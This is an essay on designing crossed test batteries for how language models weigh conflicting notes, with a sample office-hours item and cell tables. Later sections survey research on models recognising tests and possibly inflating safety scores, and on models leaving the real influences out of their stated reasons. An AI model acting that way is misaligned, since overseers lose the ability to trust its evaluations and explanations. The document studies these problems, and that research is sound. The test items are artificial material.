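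One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. All six models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, but swapping the records changed every choice by GPT-6 Sol and almost none by Qwen3.5-27B. Under the rule given earlier for weighing sources, an observer who is right half the time adds nothing, so a model should always side with the better one, as GPT-6 Sol did. The swap's effect on Qwen was still 0.7 points when the researchers kept only scenarios in which it had correctly identified the better observer both before and after the swap.

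Text order should have no effect. A large effect of event time is reasonable, because a report about 12:00 may describe a change since the trusted record of 10:00, while a report about 08:00 was out of date by then. Qwen responded to both time and order. The average order effect can also hide a difference between the two times. GPT-5.4 favoured the text placed later by 1.7 points when the report was about 08:00 and by 26.0 points when it was about 12:00.

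Two features of the experiment make the gap between identifying a record and using it less striking. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran with their providers' usual settings, so reasoning may explain some of the difference between the two groups. Also, the identification question directs the model to the observers' records, but the final question does not mention them.

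Identifying the better of two records is also easier than reading both correctly. When the two observers had equal records, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal, and in a separate test it gave both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. An identification test should therefore include some questions whose correct answer is "equal".

Another likely reason for GPT-6 Sol's tiny effect for independent evidence is that the observers' track records had already settled nearly all its choices. In the eight prompts that crossed the cues, improving both observers' track records from four to seven correct reports changed its choices by 94.3 points, which left at most 5.7 points for either of the other two cues. In a separate comparison, replacing two messages based on the same original record with two based on different records changed its choices by 42.3 points. A small effect in a crossed design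 can therefore mean that a stronger cue already determines the answer.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it. Six models estimated a figure, such as a customer retention rate, from a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed. One source sometimes supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers. When asked to review that claim alone, the models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases.

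In the conversation, they gave the source almost as much weight with impossible statistics as with valid ones. The researchers measured this weight as

weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A weight of 0 means the model followed the others, and a weight of 1 means it followed the source. Claude Opus 4.5's average weight was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. In one example, the analyst claimed 49% and the others about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval looked suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%.

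The averages include marketing claims whose flaw the models identified in only 0% to 23% of cases, even when reviewing the claims in isolation. For those claims, failure to detect the flaw is enough to explain the results. The models also criticised every valid claim in the isolated review, so criticism alone did not show that they could tell flawed claims from valid ones. The researchers were right to count only answers that named the specific flaw.

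### What extra text does to the order effect

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the cues. Just before the final question, they inserted one of four kinds of text: irrelevant text, the relevant facts in prose, the same facts in a ledger organised by source, or the ledger with a rule for weighing evidence. The irrelevant text was about as long as the ledger. The rule was to consider the sources' records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to decide by text order alone.

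The table shows two effects across all 500 scenarios. As before, a positive order effect favours the earlier text and a negative one the later text.

| Inserted text | Records: 3.5-9B | Records: 3.5-27B | Records: 3.6-27B | Order: 3.5-9B | Order: 3.5-27B | Order: 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 16.7 | −41.8 | −26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 34.9 | −16.0 | −11.7 |
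| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 26.4 | −6.6 | −3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 26.5 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 26.1 | −1.7 | −1.4 |

Adding irrelevant text alone shifted all three models towards the earlier text, by 18.2, 25.8 and 15.0 points. This cut the two larger models' preference for later text by more than half and doubled the smallest model's preference for earlier text. The researchers compare the sizes of these effects without their signs, which makes the models seem to respond in opposite ways. A simple explanation for the shift may be that the last passage loses some of its influence when other text separates it from the question, though the experiment did not test this.

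Restating the facts in prose reduced Qwen3.5-27B's order effect by 9.4 points compared with adding irrelevant text. Without that control, the reduction would have appeared to be 35.2 points. Added length can't explain the larger influence of the observers' records, however, because the irrelevant text did not increase that influence.

The rule had the largest effect on the use of records in both 27B models, which suggests that they could use the records but did not treat them as important without the rule. Strengthening one cue can also weaken another, as when adding the rule to the ledger reduced Qwen3.5-27B's event-time effect from 82.3 to 70.5 points. The smallest model still ignored the records with the rule, although it gave more weight to whether reports were independent. All three models remained 100% correct when a trusted record settled the answer, so a test with only such questions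 would have missed all these changes.

### Building the battery

The final choices in this experiment do not allow abstention, and the prompts do not vary how many words each report shares with the question. A battery based on the office question can include an option to abstain and vary the word overlap. It needs one fact that settles the answer and four cues that can each support either the right or the wrong note.

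> The company has two offices. Their hours differ and have not changed this year. Mill Street is Branch 4 and Quay Lane is Branch 7.
>
> *Facilities Department, 2 November.* At Branch 7, staff lock up at 5 p.m.
>
> *Visitor, 4 March.* At Branch 4, the office closes at 6 p.m.
>
> What time does the Mill Street office close?

The right answer is 6 p.m., because only the visitor's note is about Mill Street. The department's note is newer and official, but it covers the other office. The hours have not changed, so the older date on the visitor's note is no reason to doubt the time.

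The branch numbers identify the right note. Repeating "Mill Street" there would give that note more words in common with the question. "The office closes" shares two words with the question, and "Staff lock up" shares none. For source attribution, only the name in the header changes, whereas in Fitch's main test the sentences changed too.

In every prompt, one of the two notes comes last, one has the later date, one uses the question's words and one comes from the department. Each of these cues can belong to the right note or the wrong one, which makes 16 cells. The tester also swaps the two times, so that the right answer is 6 p.m. in one version and 5 p.m. in the other, which makes 32 prompts per item. Across items, the tester should vary which office has the lower branch number and which one the introduction mentions first.

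The table lists the 16 cells. "Right" means the cue supports the right note. The last column matters only for the half fraction described below.

| Cell | Last place | Later date | Question's words | Department | Right answer in the half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 6 p.m. |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 5 p.m. |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | 5 p.m. |
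| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 p.m. |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 5 p.m. |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 p.m. |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 6 p.m. |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 p.m. |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 5 p.m. |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | 6 p.m. |
| 11 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 6 p.m. |
| 12 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 p.m. |
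| 13 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 6 p.m. |
| 14 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 p.m. |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 5 p.m. |
| 16 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 p.m. |

The example prompt is cell 6. Each cue's column also gives the predictions for a model that follows only that cue. For example, a model that always follows the department will be right in the odd-numbered cells and wrong in the even-numbered ones. Ordinary tests often contain only prompts like cell 1, on which all of these models score 100%.

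### What each rule predicts

For each cue, the tester takes accuracy in the cells where the cue supports the right note and subtracts accuracy in the cells where it supports the wrong one. The "6 p.m." column is accuracy on prompts where the right answer is 6 p.m. minus accuracy on prompts where it is 5 p.m. These are the predicted gaps, in percentage points.

| What the model follows | Last place | Later date | Question's words | Department | "6 p.m." | Overall accuracy |
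|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last note | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Later date | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Question's words | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Department | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Most of the four cues, guessing if tied | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Preference for "6 p.m." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Branch number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A rule based on one cue scores 100% in half the cells and 0% in the other half. Any model that ignores which branch each note covers must average 50%, however it combines the cues. This is because every prompt has a partner that is identical except that the two notes' branch numbers are swapped. A model that ignores the numbers gives each time with the same probability in both prompts, but the right answer is different, so its chances of being right in the two prompts add up to one.

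Real models are likely to fall between these rules. Suppose a model uses the branch number but also leans towards the department, so that

log-odds of the right answer = 1.5 + 1.0 × source

where source is +1 if the department's note is right and −1 if the visitor's is. The log-odds are 2.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which gives accuracies of 92% and 62%. The average is 77%. A model that used the branch number correctly about 55% of the time and otherwise guessed would have the same average, but its accuracy would be 77% whichever note came from the department.

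If the tester recorded only the most likely answer, the first model would seem perfect, because even its lower accuracy is above 50%. A second cue can change that result. Suppose the same model also leans towards the last note by 0.7.

| | Last note is right | Last note is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Department's note is right** | 96% | 86% |
| **Visitor's note is right** | 77% | 45% |

The model's most likely answer is wrong only when both cues support the wrong note. A tester who started from a prompt where both cues supported the right note and changed one at a time would miss this failure. The source effect is 19 percentage points in the first column and 41 in the second. The cues add in log-odds, so this interaction comes entirely from measuring the effect in percentage points.

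### Removing the branch numbers

To test whether the model notices missing information, the tester makes a second set in which both notes begin "One branch" instead of "Branch 4" or "Branch 7". The notes keep the same length, and the dates, sources and the rest of the wording don't change. Nobody can tell from these notes which time applies to Mill Street, so the right response is to abstain. A reply that gives both times and says that the notes don't identify the office should also count as correct.

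Without the branch numbers, partner prompts become identical, so the second set's 32 prompts consist of 16 different ones that each appear twice. Running both copies shows how consistently the model responds.

When the model answers anyway, its choice shows which cue it falls back on. This is especially useful for a model that scores nearly 100% when the branch numbers are present, because those numbers may hide its other preferences, much as the observers' records left little room for independent evidence to affect GPT-6 Sol's results. The tester compares how often the model gives the department's time with how often it gives the visitor's time, then does the same for the other cues, counting abstentions in the total.

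Models may rarely abstain here, as with the conflicting tables in *Whose Facts Win?*. A model may also notice a problem without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports that five small and mid-sized models often recognised that two instructions conflicted when asked directly, but rarely mentioned the conflict while carrying out the task. Testers can check for this by asking the model separately whether the notes specify which office they cover.

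### The number of requests

With 200 items and one answer per prompt, the two sets need 12,800 requests for each model.

| Plan | Branch numbers present | Branch numbers removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts in both sets | 200 × 32 = 6,400 | 200 × 32 = 6,400 | 12,800 |
| All prompts except duplicates | 200 × 32 = 6,400 | 200 × 16 = 3,200 | 9,600 |
| Half fraction | 200 × 16 = 3,200 | 200 × 16 = 3,200 | 6,400 |

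The half fraction uses each of the 16 cells once. The last column of the cell table lists the right answer, which is 6 p.m. when an even number of cues support the wrong note and 5 p.m. otherwise. As in the earlier half fraction, the interaction of each pair of factors shares its contrast with the interaction of the other three.

For the prompts without branch numbers, this half drops only the repeats, because it contains one prompt from every pair of partners. For the prompts with branch numbers, splitting the partners means that a model that ignores the numbers may no longer average 50%. For example, a model that chooses the note with at least three of five features (the four cues and "6 p.m.") would be right in 11 of the 16 prompts, or 69%, without using the branch number. In the other half of the design, it would score 31%. The tester can solve this by using one half for 100 items and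 the other half for the remaining 100, which keeps the total at 6,400.

A few controls need few extra requests. For one randomly chosen prompt per item, the tester can run an exact repeat and a paraphrase, then ask three separate questions: which note covers Mill Street, which is newer and which comes from the department. With 200 items, these five requests per item add 1,000 to any of the totals. If a fifth of the answers change, the paraphrase control can detect only a net difference of at least about 9 percentage points, so it could miss a smaller effect of rewording.

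### An order for reading the results

Some results determine how to interpret others, so it makes sense to read them in this order.

1. **Usable replies and identification.** A model that can't say which note covers Mill Street may give wrong answers because it failed to connect the office with its branch number. Its errors would not show that it preferred a cue to a fact it had understood.

2. **Overall accuracy with the branch numbers.** A score near 50% suggests that the model ignores them or can't use them. A score near 100% leaves little room for the cues to show an effect, so the prompts without branch numbers will reveal more about its preferences.

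3. **The effect of exchanging the times.** A model that scores 50% because it always answers "6 p.m." will have a large gap here and none for the four cues.

4. **The four cue gaps.** The tester compares each gap with the average signed change caused by paraphrasing.

5. **Pairs of cues.** The tester checks whether two cues together cause errors that neither causes alone, and reports the result in both log-odds and percentage points. When a model almost always gives the same answer in a cell, its log-odds are poorly measured, as in the comparison of dated reviews, and the percentages are more informative.

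6. **Responses without the branch numbers.** The tester first counts abstentions, then looks at which notes the model followed when it answered. Pair scoring then combines the results of the two sets for each item. A model might score 100% with the branch numbers and still give the department's time in 80% of prompts without them. It would then be using the decisive fact when it is there, and relying on authority when it is not.

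## What can such a battery not show?

The office battery can show that a model follows a note more often when it comes from the Facilities Department, but not which feature of the department has this effect. The department is official, it probably knows the building better than a visitor does, and its name is a word longer. These differences are the same in all 32 prompts.

### Cues that nobody listed

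Crossing separates the cues on the tester's list from one another, but it can't separate a cue from a feature that always accompanies it. If the department's name conveys both official status, with effect A, and presumed knowledge of the building, with effect K, the source gap measures A + K in every cell. This is also aliasing, but the alias table doesn't show it because presumed knowledge isn't a factor in the design.

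Once someone has thought of the second cause, the tester can add headers that separate the two.

| | Probably knows the building | Probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Official** | Facilities Department | Press Office at headquarters |
| **Unofficial** | Regular visitor | Caller from another city |

A model can also infer facts that the prompt doesn't mention. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes one such case, from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). When the prompt said that a product cost $8 instead of $5, the model assumed that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, so its answers reflected a change in the whole market. Stating the competitors' prices prevents this, but it also draws attention to them, which distorts the simulated decision. The office battery has the same problem. Its introduction says that the hours have not changed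 this year, which may also lead the model to ignore dates. The date gap would then be smaller than in ordinary documents.

Format is another cue that is easy to miss. Researchers have tested whether models can distinguish tests from real use by showing them benchmark questions and real chats, which also differ in format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 5,733 prompts that cross format with purpose. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored 0.508 on the crossed prompts. It classified nearly all the tests in benchmark format correctly, but it also classified nearly all the real requests in that format as tests, so its earlier score had apparently come mostly from format.

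Yang and colleagues point out that even a one-word edit can change a prompt's grammar and word statistics along with its meaning, so no design can account for every cue. A tester can use several headers for each level and also ask people who don't know the test's purpose what else differs between the headers.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

Two models can have identical accuracy in all 16 cells and still process the cues differently. One might combine the source and the evidence into a general estimate of how much to trust a claim, while the other handles them separately. Researchers can investigate this in open models by changing their activations, as Kumar and Chopra did for endorsements.

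Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave small open models false claims about familiar things, then asked about those things. One prompt stated that the grass was "definitely purple", and its low-authority version called this an "unverified rumor". To find an authority direction, they compared activations for high- and low-authority prompts whose claims were true, so that the direction would not just reflect a conflict with the model's memory. Adding this direction to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracting it from high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

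These results show that the direction can control the answer, but such a strong push may not resemble anything the model does by itself. The researchers therefore also exchanged the values that the two prompts in a pair naturally had along the direction, and measured

gap closure = (rise in the low-authority prompts + fall in the high-authority prompts) / original gap

The formula for the share of the gap closed adds two changes, each of which could equal the whole gap, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. The exchange scored 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, which means it moved the answers only 15% to 34% of the way on average. Exchanges along random directions did almost nothing. These results are good evidence that the models use the direction, but most of authority's effect did not depend on it.

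The experiment also suggests that different cues share part of a mechanism, which a battery can't show because it only measures each cue's effect. Shih and colleagues found separate directions for authoritative wording, credible sources, cited evidence and consensus, and each one also changed answers to prompts that used the other cues. By contrast, replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point, and the direction from these first-person confidence prompts had little effect on any others. The other directions still changed answers to the confidence prompts, so the model could respond to the signal there, but the confident wording apparently did not produce it.

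Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In questions about countries and states, a direction learned on one topic separated high from low authority almost perfectly on the other, but exchanging values along it hardly changed the answers. The exchange may have been too weak, because the researchers changed only one layer at a time, compared with eight in the colour test. A direction learned from colours also transferred poorly to questions about what objects are made of, closing 9% of the gap compared with 57% for one learned from materials. A tester who wants to explain the office results should therefore repeat the intervention on the office items. With closed models, the tester can only report how the cues affect the answers.

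### Asking the model for its reasons

An easier option is to ask the model why it chose an answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* compares such explanations with measured effects. Six models, all now old, judged 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. One prompt labelled the first text as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, and another prompt swapped the labels. The table gives the results for five of the judges. A shift of 30 points means the judge chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950.

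| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Reasons that mention the date | Stories: shift | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Labelling a text as written by an expert rather than an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual answers by 18 points, and GPT-4o never mentioned the label.

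The date does not decide every choice, so an honest judge would not mention it every time. But a shift of 30 points means the labels changed the choice in at least 30% of pairs, so an honest judge would mention them in at least 30% of its reasons. By that standard, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date often enough on the factual answers, but no judge did on the stories.

Models' stated reasons also include cues that have no measurable effect on their choices. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, it appeared in 46% of Qwen's reasons for factual answers and 25% of Gemma's, but Qwen's choices shifted by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. A stated reason can therefore leave out a cue that affected the choice or include one that didn't.

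Models that reason before answering more often mention what influenced them, though mainly in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 33% of the final answers. These rates may depend on wording, as Fitch's position effects did. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that more explicit hints may influence more answers and be easier for models to acknowledge.

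Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter test. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, since a model can mention a preference without saying that it acted on it. In 5,000 prompts, the researchers told 15 open models about a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. They then calculated

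unreported adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning reports the decision)

All 15 models reported the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. Unreported adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because unreported adoption rose for user messages.

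Some of these matches may be coincidences, in which case the preference didn't influence the answer and the model had no influence to report. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half the time, and the overall match rates were 43% to 58%. The researchers kept only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but this only reduces the problem. Comparing each model's answers under the two opposite preferences would show how many answers the cue changed.

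Stated reasons are still useful for finding cues the tester forgot. If several explanations mention that the department "would know its own building", the tester can add that cue to the next battery and measure its effect.

### Real documents and long conversations

Crossing gives every combination of cues equal weight, but real documents don't. In the earlier example, a model was right 92% of the time when the department's note was right and 62% when the visitor's was, an average of 77%. If the department's note is right nine times out of ten in a company's real files, the model's expected accuracy there is

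0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 62% = 89%

The battery average is therefore a poor forecast of accuracy in use. A tester who needs a forecast can count how often each combination occurs in a sample of real documents and weight each combination's score by its frequency.

Effects measured in short prompts may change in longer ones. In questions about countries and states, Shih and colleagues found that high authority raised the share of answers that followed the false claim by 45 and 49 percentage points. When they added redundant sentences to the prompts, the effects fell to 12 and 7 points, and irrelevant padding had a similar effect. An authority effect measured with two short notes could therefore be much smaller in a long conversation. Running a few of the cells inside real email threads or long chats would show whether the main effects persist.

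### When the model recognises a test

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The researchers also found an unlisted cue in this kind of experiment, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript. It explained 11.25% of the variation in judgements when six models each judged transcripts from all six. The scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but a model may not consider the question unprompted.

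It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. If models behaved better because they thought they were being tested, calling the situation real should not have reduced compliance too. The results support the idea that models respond to serious framing more than the idea that tests make them look safer.

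Research on models that say they are being tested has produced conflicting results. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that such statements are associated with inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that these statements have little effect on behaviour. Both findings could be right if models differ. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that changing activations related to test awareness had effects on safety behaviour that varied in size and direction between models.

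Searching the output for such statements is also a weak check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the activations of six open models distinguished tests from real use, but that this signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

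Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. A question about closing times may therefore be less affected. The experiment by Gema and colleagues is closer to a cue battery. Up to 14.1% of a model's responses in one condition mentioned a test, but excluding all such responses did not narrow any model's difference between tools and user messages by more than 0.2 percentage points. Recognizing a test could still have affected responses that didn't mention it.

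To make the model less likely to recognize the test, a tester can use a task that someone would plausibly want done. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. The model could recognize the office prompt as a test because few people would identify an office by a street name in one sentence and a branch number in the next. A more natural task with the same logic would have a customer ask about an order that the notes identify by number.

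### Does the score measure the ability it is named after?

A tester might call the source gap "deference to authority" and the share of abstentions "uncertainty handling", but whether a score measures what it is named for is a question of *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what they were said to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between reviewers on 46 papers that were read twice was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only up to 2024.

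Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which would apply to the office battery as follows.

| Recommendation | In the office battery |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | State whether "authority" means official status, expertise or both |
| Measure only that | Check separately that the model can match Mill Street to Branch 4 |
| Use representative items | Include topics other than closing times |
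| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say which items come from older tests, and what was wrong with them |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items unpublished, in case the others enter training data |
| Use statistics | Report a confidence interval for every cue gap |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether wrong answers come from a cue or from misreading the format |
| Justify the test | Explain how choosing between two notes resembles the intended use |

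The first recommendation matters most for abstention. The version without branch numbers tests only one kind of missing information, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that results varied greatly between kinds. The data therefore support the label "abstains when the notes don't identify the office", but not the broader label "handles uncertainty".

To justify a broader label, a tester can check whether models that do well on one test of the ability also do well on others. Large models tend to do better on most tests, though, so this agreement may reflect size rather than a shared ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when statistical models are used to explain many benchmark scores by a few abilities, the main "ability" is often just model size. Kearns's own method includes size explicitly to separate it from the abilities.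 A tester with only a few models can choose ones of similar size and see whether the scores still agree.
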